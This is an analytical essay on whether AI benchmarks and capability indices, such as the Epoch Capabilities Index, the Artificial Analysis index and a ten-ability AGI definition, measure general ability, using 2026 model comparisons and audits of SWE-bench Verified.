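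Studies of language models nearly always find a general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) also reported 75% for the first component of eight tests in Danish. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac reported 65.6% for 12 tests. A general factor alone did not fit their data well, so they added a weaker one for reading, writing and specialised knowledge.

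These figures are roughly what we would expect from Epoch AI's correlations. If every pair of 15 tests had a correlation of 0.73, a single component would account for (1 + 14 × 0.73)/15, or 75%, of the variation.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its 75% figure as a limitation of current benchmarks, because it means that many of them measure the same thing. This overlap is compatible with the argument for general conclusions, since if ten benchmarks mostly measure one ability, a model's score on a similar eleventh is easy to predict. But the ten then provide less evidence about a different kind of work than ten benchmarks of different abilities would.

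### How the choice of models can inflate the factor

Suppose that three old models and three new ones take a law test and a mathematics test:

| Model | Law | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 20 | 30 |
| Old 2 | 25 | 25 |
| Old 3 | 30 | 20 |
| New 1 | 70 | 80 |
| New 2 | 75 | 75 |
| New 3 | 80 | 70 |

Across all six models, the correlation between law and mathematics scores is 0.95, and a single component accounts for 97% of the variation. Among the three new models, the correlation is −1, so the better a model is at law, the worse it is at mathematics. The general factor is real and correctly implies that any new model will beat any old one on both tests, but it doesn't help someone choose between the new models.

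Epoch AI warns that its own correlations have this weakness. The models with a METR time horizon range from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that differ this much in ability will rank in the same order on almost any test. Some of the correlations also use as few as five models, and two unrelated rankings of five models have a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

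A model's size may explain part of the factor. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell and colleagues studied 29 models and found three factors. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the largest factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. If larger models are better at most things, size is a good basis for predicting scores, but it is less useful for comparing the leading systems, which are probably all very large.

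The choice of tests also affects the result, as Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) acknowledge in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a varied set of tests that included video, computer use and a factory-building game, and the first component accounted for only about half of the variation. Many models had not taken every test, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on the five nearest cases in the data. Even the figure of one half may be too high, because such estimates tend to follow the patterns already in the data.

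### The second dimension

Studies agree much less about what remains after the general factor. Burnell and colleagues called their three factors comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The tests behind the language modelling factor mostly measured how well a model predicted text, so that factor may partly reflect the method of measurement. Ruan and colleagues found that the first three components accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first was an average of all the tests, the second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming.

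Models scored high on Epoch AI's second component if they were good at using computers and carrying out long office tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

This component is small and only borderline significant when compared with random data. But the leading models all score highly on the first component, so differences on smaller components like this one can determine which model is better at a particular job.

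Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and a developer who improves it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each one separately. Benchmark scores would rise together in both worlds.

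The two explanations lead to different predictions about untested domains. If the deep explanation is right, a system that leads in law and chemistry will probably do well in nursing too. If the contingent one is right, it will do well in nursing only if its developer has worked on nursing. More correlations between popular benchmarks can't show which is right, because developers have the most reason to work on those tests.

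Epoch AI considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. It sees stronger evidence in the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data, though that training may also help with other tasks. A better test would be to check whether the ranking on an unusual benchmark that no model had trained for matched the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models have trained on.

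Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduces EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models learn from experience. It reports that they struggle, but low scores alone don't count against a general factor. The benchmark could count against one if the models that do best elsewhere did no better than others on it.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns the general factor into a scale. Its method comes from Ho and colleagues (2025), who wanted to compare models that had taken different tests. They describe it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and it works as follows:

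1. Epoch AI collects scores between 0 and 1 from its own tests, independent leaderboards and developers' reports. A model needs at least four scores to be included.
2. Each model has an unknown capability, C. Each benchmark has an unknown difficulty, D, and an unknown slope, α, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability.
3. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))). This is 50% when the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.
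4. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that together come closest to all the actual scores.
5. Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

The fourth step connects models that have no test in common. Suppose an old model has taken only an easy benchmark, a new one has taken only a hard benchmark, and a third model has taken both. The third model's scores help show how much harder the hard benchmark is, so the other two models can be compared.

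The same formula predicts scores on tests that a model has not taken. Suppose the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130 and the hard one 160, both with a slope of 0.1. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. The formula also shows the effect of saturation. Models with ECIs of 170 and 180 should score 98% and 99% on the easy benchmark, but 73% and 88% on the hard one.

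Actual scores fit these curves well. The median correlation between the ECI and an individual benchmark is 0.90 (range 0.46 to 0.96), though part of this agreement is automatic because the index is calculated from the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues also compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizons. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, chrisg777's blog summary of the paper, reports that single benchmarks predicted the horizons less well than these estimates did, typically accounting for 62% of the variation. It also reports that the largest errors in predicting individual benchmark scores follow patterns similar to Claudiness.

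However, predicting a score requires the benchmark's difficulty and slope, which Epoch AI can estimate only after other models have taken it. The index can predict a new model's score on a law test that a dozen others have taken, but not on a nursing test that hasn't been written yet.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) allows for models that are better in some domains than in others. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and gives the example of a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. It says a highly specialised model may have a low ECI despite being very capable in its own domain.

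The value of a point is less clear. Epoch AI says a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of each step comes from the statistical model's assumptions, as it does with IQ. This matters more for claims about how far ahead a system is than about which system is ahead.

### What a lead in general ability implies

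Suppose the general factor accounts for 75% of the variation in scores on every test, and the rest is independent across tests and systems. If system A leads system B by d standard deviations on the general factor (a standard deviation measures how widely the systems are spread), the chance that A scores higher on any one test is Φ(1.22d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| A's lead in standard deviations | Chance of leading on one test | On all of 20 tests | On all of 1,000 tests |
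|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 62% | about 1 in 14,000 | almost zero |
| 1 | 89% | 10% | almost zero |
| 2 | 99.3% | 87% | under 0.1% |
| 4 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 99.95% |

The last row is the best case for a general conclusion. A system several generations ahead of another will very probably beat it on any test of this kind, and even a modest sample of tests would reveal such a large lead. When two systems are close in general ability, the same general factor hardly ever puts one ahead on every test.

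The figures in all four rows hold only if the tests depend strongly on the general factor. If A leads by two standard deviations on that factor but a test has a loading of only 0.3, the factor accounts for 9% of the variation in scores, and A's chance of leading on the test is 67%, not 99.3%. Carpentry or calming a frightened patient might have a low loading or a high one, and nobody can know which until several systems have been tested on it. A strong factor among 39 benchmarks is therefore good evidence about a fortieth of the same kind, but much weaker evidence about work that no benchmark resembles.

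### GPT-6 Astra against Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. Astra took first place on the Epoch index. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) compared the two models on nine tests. It describes four of its sources as independent. These are apparently the last four in this table, and the other figures seem to come from the developers.

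| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Source of figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 64.6% | 52.6% | Developers |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 55.8% | Developers |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 31.4% | Developers |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | 65.0% | Developers |
| OSWorld 2 | 72.6% | 72.9% | Developers |
| AA-Briefcase (Elo) | 1,562 | 1,662 | Independent |
| LiveBench | 82.2 | 83.4 | Independent |
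| ARC-AGI-2 | 95% | 90% | Independent |
| WebDev Arena (Elo) | 1,797 | 1,762 | Independent |

Astra leads on five tests and Fable 5.1 on four, so neither is better on every test. Some of the leads are too small to mean much. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, published later, gives Astra 68.1% on Terminal-Bench-Science instead of 64.6%. This 3.5-point difference for the same model on the same test is larger than Astra's lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The gap of nearly eight points on Humanity's Last Exam is harder to dismiss, though the two companies may have given their models different tools.

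Independent tests also show different models leading on different benchmarks. In its own runs of Terminal-Bench 4.0, Artificial Analysis found a larger lead for Astra, 59.1% to 52.0%, but Fable 5.1 did better on AA-Briefcase, which consists of long business projects. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) also concludes that neither model wins every independent test.

### How Artificial Analysis changed the result

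The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of several benchmarks. In September 2026, the company changed those benchmarks twice within days. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, an article by the Turkish broadcaster, gives the scores of the two models under each version:

| Version | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 61 | 66 |
| 4.2 | 55 | 57 |
| 4.3 | 53 | 53 |

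Fable 5.1's five-point lead disappeared although neither model had changed. Artificial Analysis had sensible reasons for its revisions. In version 4.2, it removed GPQA Diamond, a saturated science test, and added AA-Briefcase and a test of reasoning about long documents. It also doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40%, to make cheating harder. Version 4.3 added harder programming tasks and a broader test of office work.

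The tie depended on how Artificial Analysis weighted and scaled the tests. Terminal-Bench 4.0 had a weight of 10%, so Astra's 7.1-point lead there added about 0.7 points to its index score. Fable 5.1 led by 100 Elo points on AA-Briefcase, which had a weight of 15%. Artificial Analysis now converts Elo ratings to the scale of the other scores by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. By that formula, Fable 5.1's lead equals five percentage points on the test and adds 0.75 points to its index score. Dividing by 1,500 instead would add a full point, and nothing about the models determines which divisor is right.

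Earlier versions had similar effects. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reports that version 4.0, in January 2026, reduced the highest score from 73 to 50. The top three models scored 50, 49 and 48 on that version. In August, Artificial Analysis replaced the AI models that mark some of the answers. Most scores moved by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7, more than the gap between first and third place in January.

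Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first on 22 September and Claude Sonnet 5.5 second six days later. Astra still led the Epoch index that month, so which system ranked best depended on the index. Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. It mainly tests English text, and the company measures speech, visual reasoning and other languages separately.

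### Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

One system sometimes beats an important rival on every test in a published list. In Anthropic's table for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, the new model scores higher than Fable 5.1 on all eleven benchmarks with results for both. It also scores higher than GPT-6 Astra on all ten benchmarks with results for those two models, including tests of computer use, robotics, science and business projects. A large lead on a general factor would produce roughly this pattern, although Anthropic chose the tests.

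Fable 5.2 doesn't outscore every other model on every benchmark in the table. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 53.9% on AutomationBench, compared with 51.4% for Fable 5.2, and Opus 5.5 has a higher Elo rating on AA-Briefcase, 1,800 to 1,785.

The figures for cybersecurity and protein design come from a related model, Mythos 5.2. The public version of Fable 5.2 has safeguards that pass many questions on biology and cybersecurity to less capable models. So in two domains that Anthropic tested, many users won't get the performance in the table.

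Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6 Astra in Anthropic's table, but not on every test outside it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 points more than Fable 5.2. GPT-6 Astra therefore scored 0.3 points more than Fable 5.2 on that test.

That margin is far too small to show which of the two is better. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the score for Fable 5.2 covers only 113 of the 122 tasks, because the other nine had used a fallback model. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead of 5.5 points is more secure. The nine missing tasks could account for it only if one of the models scored about 70 points above its own average on them.

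OpenAI also claims that its model's pass rate on a set of legal assignments is more than twice Fable 5.2's. This is again the developer's own comparison, on tests it chose to publicise. Both companies could be reporting accurately, even if each lists the tests on which its own model looks best.

### How often the lead changes hands

Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, counts 12 occasions between March 2023 and November 2026 when the record on the Epoch index passed from one company to another. That averages about one change every three and a half months, but the changes were unevenly spaced. GPT-4 held the record longest, near the start of the period.

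The lead has changed hands more often recently. ProPakistani reports that in June 2026 Claude Fable 5 took the record from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, by 161 to 160. It was the first Anthropic model to lead since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. OpenAI had regained the lead with GPT-6 Astra by September, and Anthropic took it back in November, when Fable 5.2 scored 174.

Some of these changes may not reflect a real difference in ability. Epoch AI gives 90% confidence intervals of 142.6 to 147.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 145.3 to 148.5 for OpenAI's o3, which replaced it as the record holder. The intervals overlap, so the evidence that o3 was better overall is fairly weak. A one-point lead, like Fable 5's in June, is even weaker evidence.

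A one-point lead also doesn't last long. The highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or about one point every 26 days.

Epoch AI recalculates its whole index when it adds models and benchmarks, which can move old scores by a few points, enough to reverse a narrow lead from years ago. By contrast, according to Globaia, version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index gave new scores only to the newest models, so it could no longer show how the lead had changed since 2023.

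## Whether a multi-domain test measures general ability

Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis each combine many scores into one number, which they call capability or intelligence. This number could rank systems consistently but measure something narrower than its name suggests, such as skill at questions that are easy to mark. It would then have low construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the quality in its name.

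### Four questions about a test

A driving examiner wants to know whether a candidate will drive safely in general, but sees only half an hour of driving. We can judge such a test with four questions, the first three of which correspond to kinds of validity that Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring what Matters*:

- Does the content cover the domain? A test with no driving in the dark leaves out an important part of it.
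- Do the scores agree with related measures, and less closely with unrelated ones? The candidates who pass should mostly be those whose instructors thought they were ready. If the results matched the candidates' vocabulary better than their instructors' opinions, something would be wrong.
- Do the scores predict an outcome outside the test? People who pass easily should have fewer accidents in the following years.
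- Do the scores mean the same for people and machines? Examiners don't check whether a candidate can recognise a child on a bicycle, because practically everyone who can steer and park can do that too. A self-driving car might steer and park perfectly and still miss the child.

The same test score can mean different things for a person and an AI system, which affects every comparison with a human baseline. A medical licensing exam is a reasonable test of doctors partly because the people who take it have also spent years with patients, so the exam doesn't need to check for that experience. An AI system with the same score doesn't have it.

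### The missing outside measure

We can check a driving test against accident records, but we have no similar record of which AI system is better at everything. To check whether a benchmark had identified the better system, we would need another way to find out which system was better in every domain, and that would make the benchmark unnecessary.

Comparing a new benchmark with an older one doesn't solve this problem. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that researchers have properly validated few benchmarks, if any, so a new one that agrees with an old one may only share its faults. They instead ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the quality each claims to measure, and dropped eight that were saturated or had formatting problems. They then checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models more similarly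 than benchmarks in different groups.

In the study by Desai and colleagues, capability tests with the same label often agreed no better with each other than with tests that had a different label. For example, rankings on reasoning tests agreed with rankings on knowledge tests about as well as with rankings on other reasoning tests. A strong general factor would produce this result, and the study did not remove its effect. The open models also ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and such a wide range of sizes can raise correlations by itself. The result therefore doesn't show that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability, but a high score on a test labelled "reasoning" may be no better evidence of reasoning in particular than a high score on a knowledge test.

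Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, a shared answer format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Benchmarks that used an AI model as the judge were especially similar. Two tests in an index may therefore agree because they use the same kind of marking.

Desai and colleagues also found benchmarks that seem to be mislabeled. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must answer who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other tests of bias.

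This method can detect a benchmark that doesn't belong with its group, but not a fault that all the benchmarks share. If none of them tested patient care, their results could agree perfectly and we would still know nothing about how well the systems care for patients.

The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl developed the idea of construct validity in 1955 for qualities that have no agreed outside measure. They recommended forming a theory of how the quality relates to things we can observe, then testing those relations. A theory of general ability in AI might predict that the system that scores highest on the general factor will also do best at a kind of work that no developer has trained for. A series of successful predictions would support the theory, though the theory could still fail in the next domain.

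### Grover's museum and Chollet's criteria

Raji and colleagues argue that the content of tests of general ability is inadequate for measuring it. They compare such tests to a museum in a 1974 *Sesame Street* book that is supposed to hold everything, with rooms that include a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall. When the monster Grover thinks he has seen everything in the museum, he opens a door labelled "Everything Else" and finds himself outside.

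The more serious problem is that multi-domain benchmarks have no rule for choosing what to include, whereas pollsters choose their samples by a rule. GLUE, a nine-task language benchmark, began with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues, many of which were rejected for practical reasons such as licensing problems and complicated formats. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words that other researchers had built for a different purpose. In the 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States, 1.2% from India and 1% from China.

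People have nevertheless drawn broad conclusions from such tests. When one of Microsoft's models passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE in 2021, the company called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

Raji and colleagues conclude that adding more tasks to a benchmark would not help it measure general ability. That is right if the claim being tested is that one system is better at literally everything. For a more limited claim, such as one about all the work in a particular hospital, adding tasks could help a good deal if the testers chose them at random from a list of that work.

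François Chollet had already suggested a different solution in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He agreed that skill at a fixed set of tasks is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with more training data or build their own knowledge of the tasks into the system. He wanted a test to measure how efficiently a system learns. His criteria for a good test were roughly these:

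- It states what its scores should predict, and how well they do so.
- Other researchers can reproduce its results.
- Its tasks are new to both the system and its developers.
- It takes into account how much experience the system has had.
- It lists the knowledge that it assumes.
- It is fair to people and machines, because it assumes only knowledge that people have and requires no more practice than a person would need.

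These criteria deal with part of the museum problem, since a developer can't prepare a system for tasks that nobody has seen. They also directly address the fourth question about validity, which few other tests do. But new tasks don't necessarily cover the domain. The ARC-AGI puzzles are unfamiliar to the systems tested on them, but they are all puzzles, and learning the rules of a small game quickly may have little to do with learning to calm a frightened patient.

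Chollet's first criterion is probably the hardest to meet. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) compare results on the first two versions of ARC-AGI with results on three tests of more practical tasks and on LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers. A model that did better on ARC-AGI didn't necessarily do better on the others.

This is weak evidence against ARC-AGI, because Chollet didn't design it to predict which answers people like. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) cites research showing that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on LMArena and published only the best result. Both measures are imperfect, so their disagreement alone can't show which one is wrong.

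### A review of 445 benchmarks

To find out how common such weaknesses are, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, none later than 2024. They kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. One of OpenAI's smaller models, GPT-4o mini, screened these and left 522, and 29 expert reviewers then selected the 445 that introduced a new or substantially modified benchmark. The reviewers answered 21 questions about each paper. These are some of the main results:

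| Practice | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Define the quality that the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Select at least some tasks because they were easy to obtain | 39.3% |
| Select at least some tasks at random | 17.1% |
| Score at least partly by exact match with a stored answer | 81.3% |
| Compare the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Use statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
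| Give evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

The 39.3% includes the 12.3% that relied entirely on convenient sources and the 27.0% that relied on them partly, although a later passage of the review seems to give 27.0% as the total.

Of the 78.2% of papers that gave a definition, nearly half defined a quality whose meaning is disputed, such as harmlessness, so only about 41% of all the papers had a widely accepted definition.

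Taking questions from convenient sources can subtly distort a test. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. The questions use numbers that people can handle on paper, so a high score is a poor predictor of how well a model handles larger ones.

Bean and colleagues also show that the validity of a score depends on the claim it is meant to support. They judge GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but are less satisfied with its use as a test of logical reasoning. The second claim needs much more evidence, even though the questions and scores are the same.

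The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers had an agreement of 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and it ends before Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-3. A paper that gives no evidence of validity may still describe a good test. But five papers in six compare models without any statistics, so readers often can't tell whether the leader's advantage is larger than chance would produce.

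### Ten human abilities as a definition of AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to set out what a test of general ability should cover. Its 33 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of claims about AI. The paper defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult.

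They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of factor analysis of human test scores. It divides general intelligence into broad abilities, and these into many narrow ones. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, gave each a maximum of 10 points, and assessed two OpenAI models:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
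|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a term from economics | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a geometry problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list and reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what somebody said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
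| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy a text as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 on seven of the ten abilities and the same on the other three, so no weighting of the abilities could put GPT-4 ahead. GPT-5's total of 57%, which people often quote as a measure of progress towards AGI, is much less reliable.

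*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) traces the ten abilities to a list of sixteen by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, with six physical or sensory abilities left out. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that they wanted to measure the mind and not the body it controls. This is reasonable, but it excludes most of the skills used in carpentry and many of those used in nursing. Jolakoski and colleagues reduce the ten abilities to two for their mathematical model of how AI might affect human thinking.

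*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition for using a theory that the definition's proponents can't rewrite to get the verdict they want. This protection isn't complete, because McGrew, who helped develop the theory, is one of the definition's 33 authors. The same paper points out that they also had to decide how to adapt human tests to machines, what kind of memory to allow, and how to weight and combine the scores, none of which the theory settles.

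Hendrycks and colleagues say they weighted the ten abilities equally to give priority to breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. The skills within those abilities are weighted unequally. Recognising speech is worth four points, calculus two, and working out an unstated rule from feedback one.

GPT-5's total also depends on how we divide and weight the abilities. If we treated knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics as a single ability, and gave the resulting eight abilities equal weights, the total would fall from 57% to 47%. If we kept the three separate, gave each 20%, and split the remaining 40% among the other seven, it would rise to 74%.

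The total is an ordinary average, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes. An average fits badly with Hendrycks and colleagues' own comparison of the mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. Taken literally, that comparison would make the total equal to the lowest of the ten scores, and GPT-5 would get zero because it scores zero for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could reach 90% while suffering from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

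Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes how people differ, grouping tests together when the same people tend to do well on them. AI systems need not follow the same pattern, and the evidence so far suggests they don't follow it closely. Burnell and colleagues found only three factors among language models, and Desai and colleagues found little distinction between tests of knowledge and tests of reasoning.

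A task may also measure different things in a person and a machine. Asking a person to repeat a list of words they have just heard tests their working memory. A chatbot still has the list in the text of the conversation, so for the chatbot the task is closer to copying from a page.

A system's long-term memory, such as its ability to recall yesterday's conversation, may depend on whether its harness saved any notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call such methods "capability contortions", which make up for a weakness without removing it. They argue that filling a model's input with old material is expensive and won't work for tasks that require weeks of such material. They may be right, and an experiment could test this. But if a system with notes could recall everything that a person with a good memory could, most users wouldn't care how it did so.

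Hendrycks and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that people are the only existing example of general intelligence, so human abilities are the natural place to start. They also specify kinds of task instead of a fixed set of questions, so evaluators can use the best tests available at the time and reword questions to catch a model that has memorised the answers. This should make the definition last longer than an ordinary benchmark. But two evaluators may choose different tests and reach different totals, which makes small differences between systems hard to interpret.

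As of August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so newer systems had no official total.

New scores wouldn't show which of the best systems is strongest at mathematics. GPT-5 already has full marks, so GPT-6 Astra, which solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4, could not score any higher. The scale stops at the level of a well-educated adult, so it is more useful for finding gaps in a system's abilities than for ranking systems above that level. Hendrycks and colleagues treat superintelligence as a separate concept and use Bostrom's definition of it.

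### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

Even a benchmark with realistic content can give misleading scores if its marking is wrong. SWE-bench contains 2,294 real problems from public software projects. A system has to change a project's code, and the project's own automatic tests check whether the change works. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 problems that people checked, and companies regularly quoted their models' scores on it when they released them. The best systems scored about 80%.

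In February 2026, OpenAI announced it would stop reporting these scores. According to Landgrebe and Smith, its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For example, some of the automatic tests rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which suggests the models had seen those solutions in training.

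Faulty tests make a system look worse than it is, and memorised solutions make it look better. About 82 of the problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If no system could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and a system that scored 80% would have solved about 96% of the sound problems. As with errors in an answer key, a score above 84% would then suggest memorisation.

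The audit covered only problems that a model had often failed, which were more likely to have faults, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the other 362 problems.

Landgrebe and Smith, who believe that AGI is mathematically impossible, use the audit to argue that rising scores are poor evidence of general ability. The memorised solutions support their argument, but the faulty tests don't, because they marked some of the models' correct solutions as wrong.

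A newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, includes private commercial code that models are unlikely to have seen. Leading models scored about 23% on it when it was released, while comparable models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith point out that the new problems are also longer and harder, so memorisation explains only part of the gap. Using private code also doesn't prevent faulty tests, and it makes them harder for outsiders to find.

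### Measuring generality or testing for specific uses

Dhar and colleagues want researchers to measure how general a system is instead of how intelligent it is. They reject the common assumptions that some fixed set of tasks represents intelligence and that intelligence is a real property that explains success on those tasks. We can measure how well a system does over a wide range of tasks without making either assumption.

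They illustrate this with three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first prepares a robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The second looks for a general "athletic intelligence" but doesn't find one that works for all three sports. The third aims for good performance in all three and succeeds. The example is less convincing because the third engineer knew in advance that polo would be included.

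Dhar and colleagues first define generality as average performance over a task distribution. They then point out that two systems with the same average may differ greatly, since one may fail only the hardest tasks and the other only trivial ones. They therefore plot a system's success rate against task difficulty and measure generality as 1 divided by the spread of this curve, so a system whose successes are scattered over a wide range of difficulty gets a low score.

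The measure captures something important about reliability, but it can rate a less capable system as more general. If one system solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, and another solves every task up to difficulty 4, the published formula gives the first eight times as much generality. Yet the second can do everything the first can and much more. The measure therefore makes sense only alongside a separate measure of how much a system can do. It also requires a scale of difficulty, and tasks that are hard for people may be easy for machines.

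Raji and colleagues prefer benchmarks for concrete tasks in a known setting. They cite the machine learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who noted that 80% accuracy might be enough for sorting irises, while someone who plans to eat a wild mushroom may need more than 99%. An average of the two accuracies would not show whether a system was good enough for either task. For broader questions about how a system behaves, Raji and colleagues recommend other methods, such as studying its errors, trying to make it fail, and removing parts of it to see what each contributes.

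A large advantage of testing for a specific use is that the use often supplies the missing outside measure. A hospital that wants a system to draft discharge letters can count the mistakes doctors find in them. If another hospital with different patients finds that a different system makes fewer mistakes, both hospitals can be right.

People can't run a separate trial for every use of an AI system, because they use the same system for a great many purposes, including some that nobody expected. Measuring generality is more practical, provided that somebody chooses a sensible distribution of tasks. A company could draw tasks at random from its own work and compare the systems' average scores. Those averages would measure generality within the company, which is nearly the same as testing the systems for its specific uses.

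Dhar and colleagues offer a theorem in support of testing on many tasks. It implies that results from n tasks reduce the margin of error for new tasks by a factor of about √n, so 16 tasks would give about a quarter of the margin from one task. But the new tasks have to come from the same distribution as the tested ones. For example, a law firm that tested two systems on its own work would learn very little about which system a hospital should choose.
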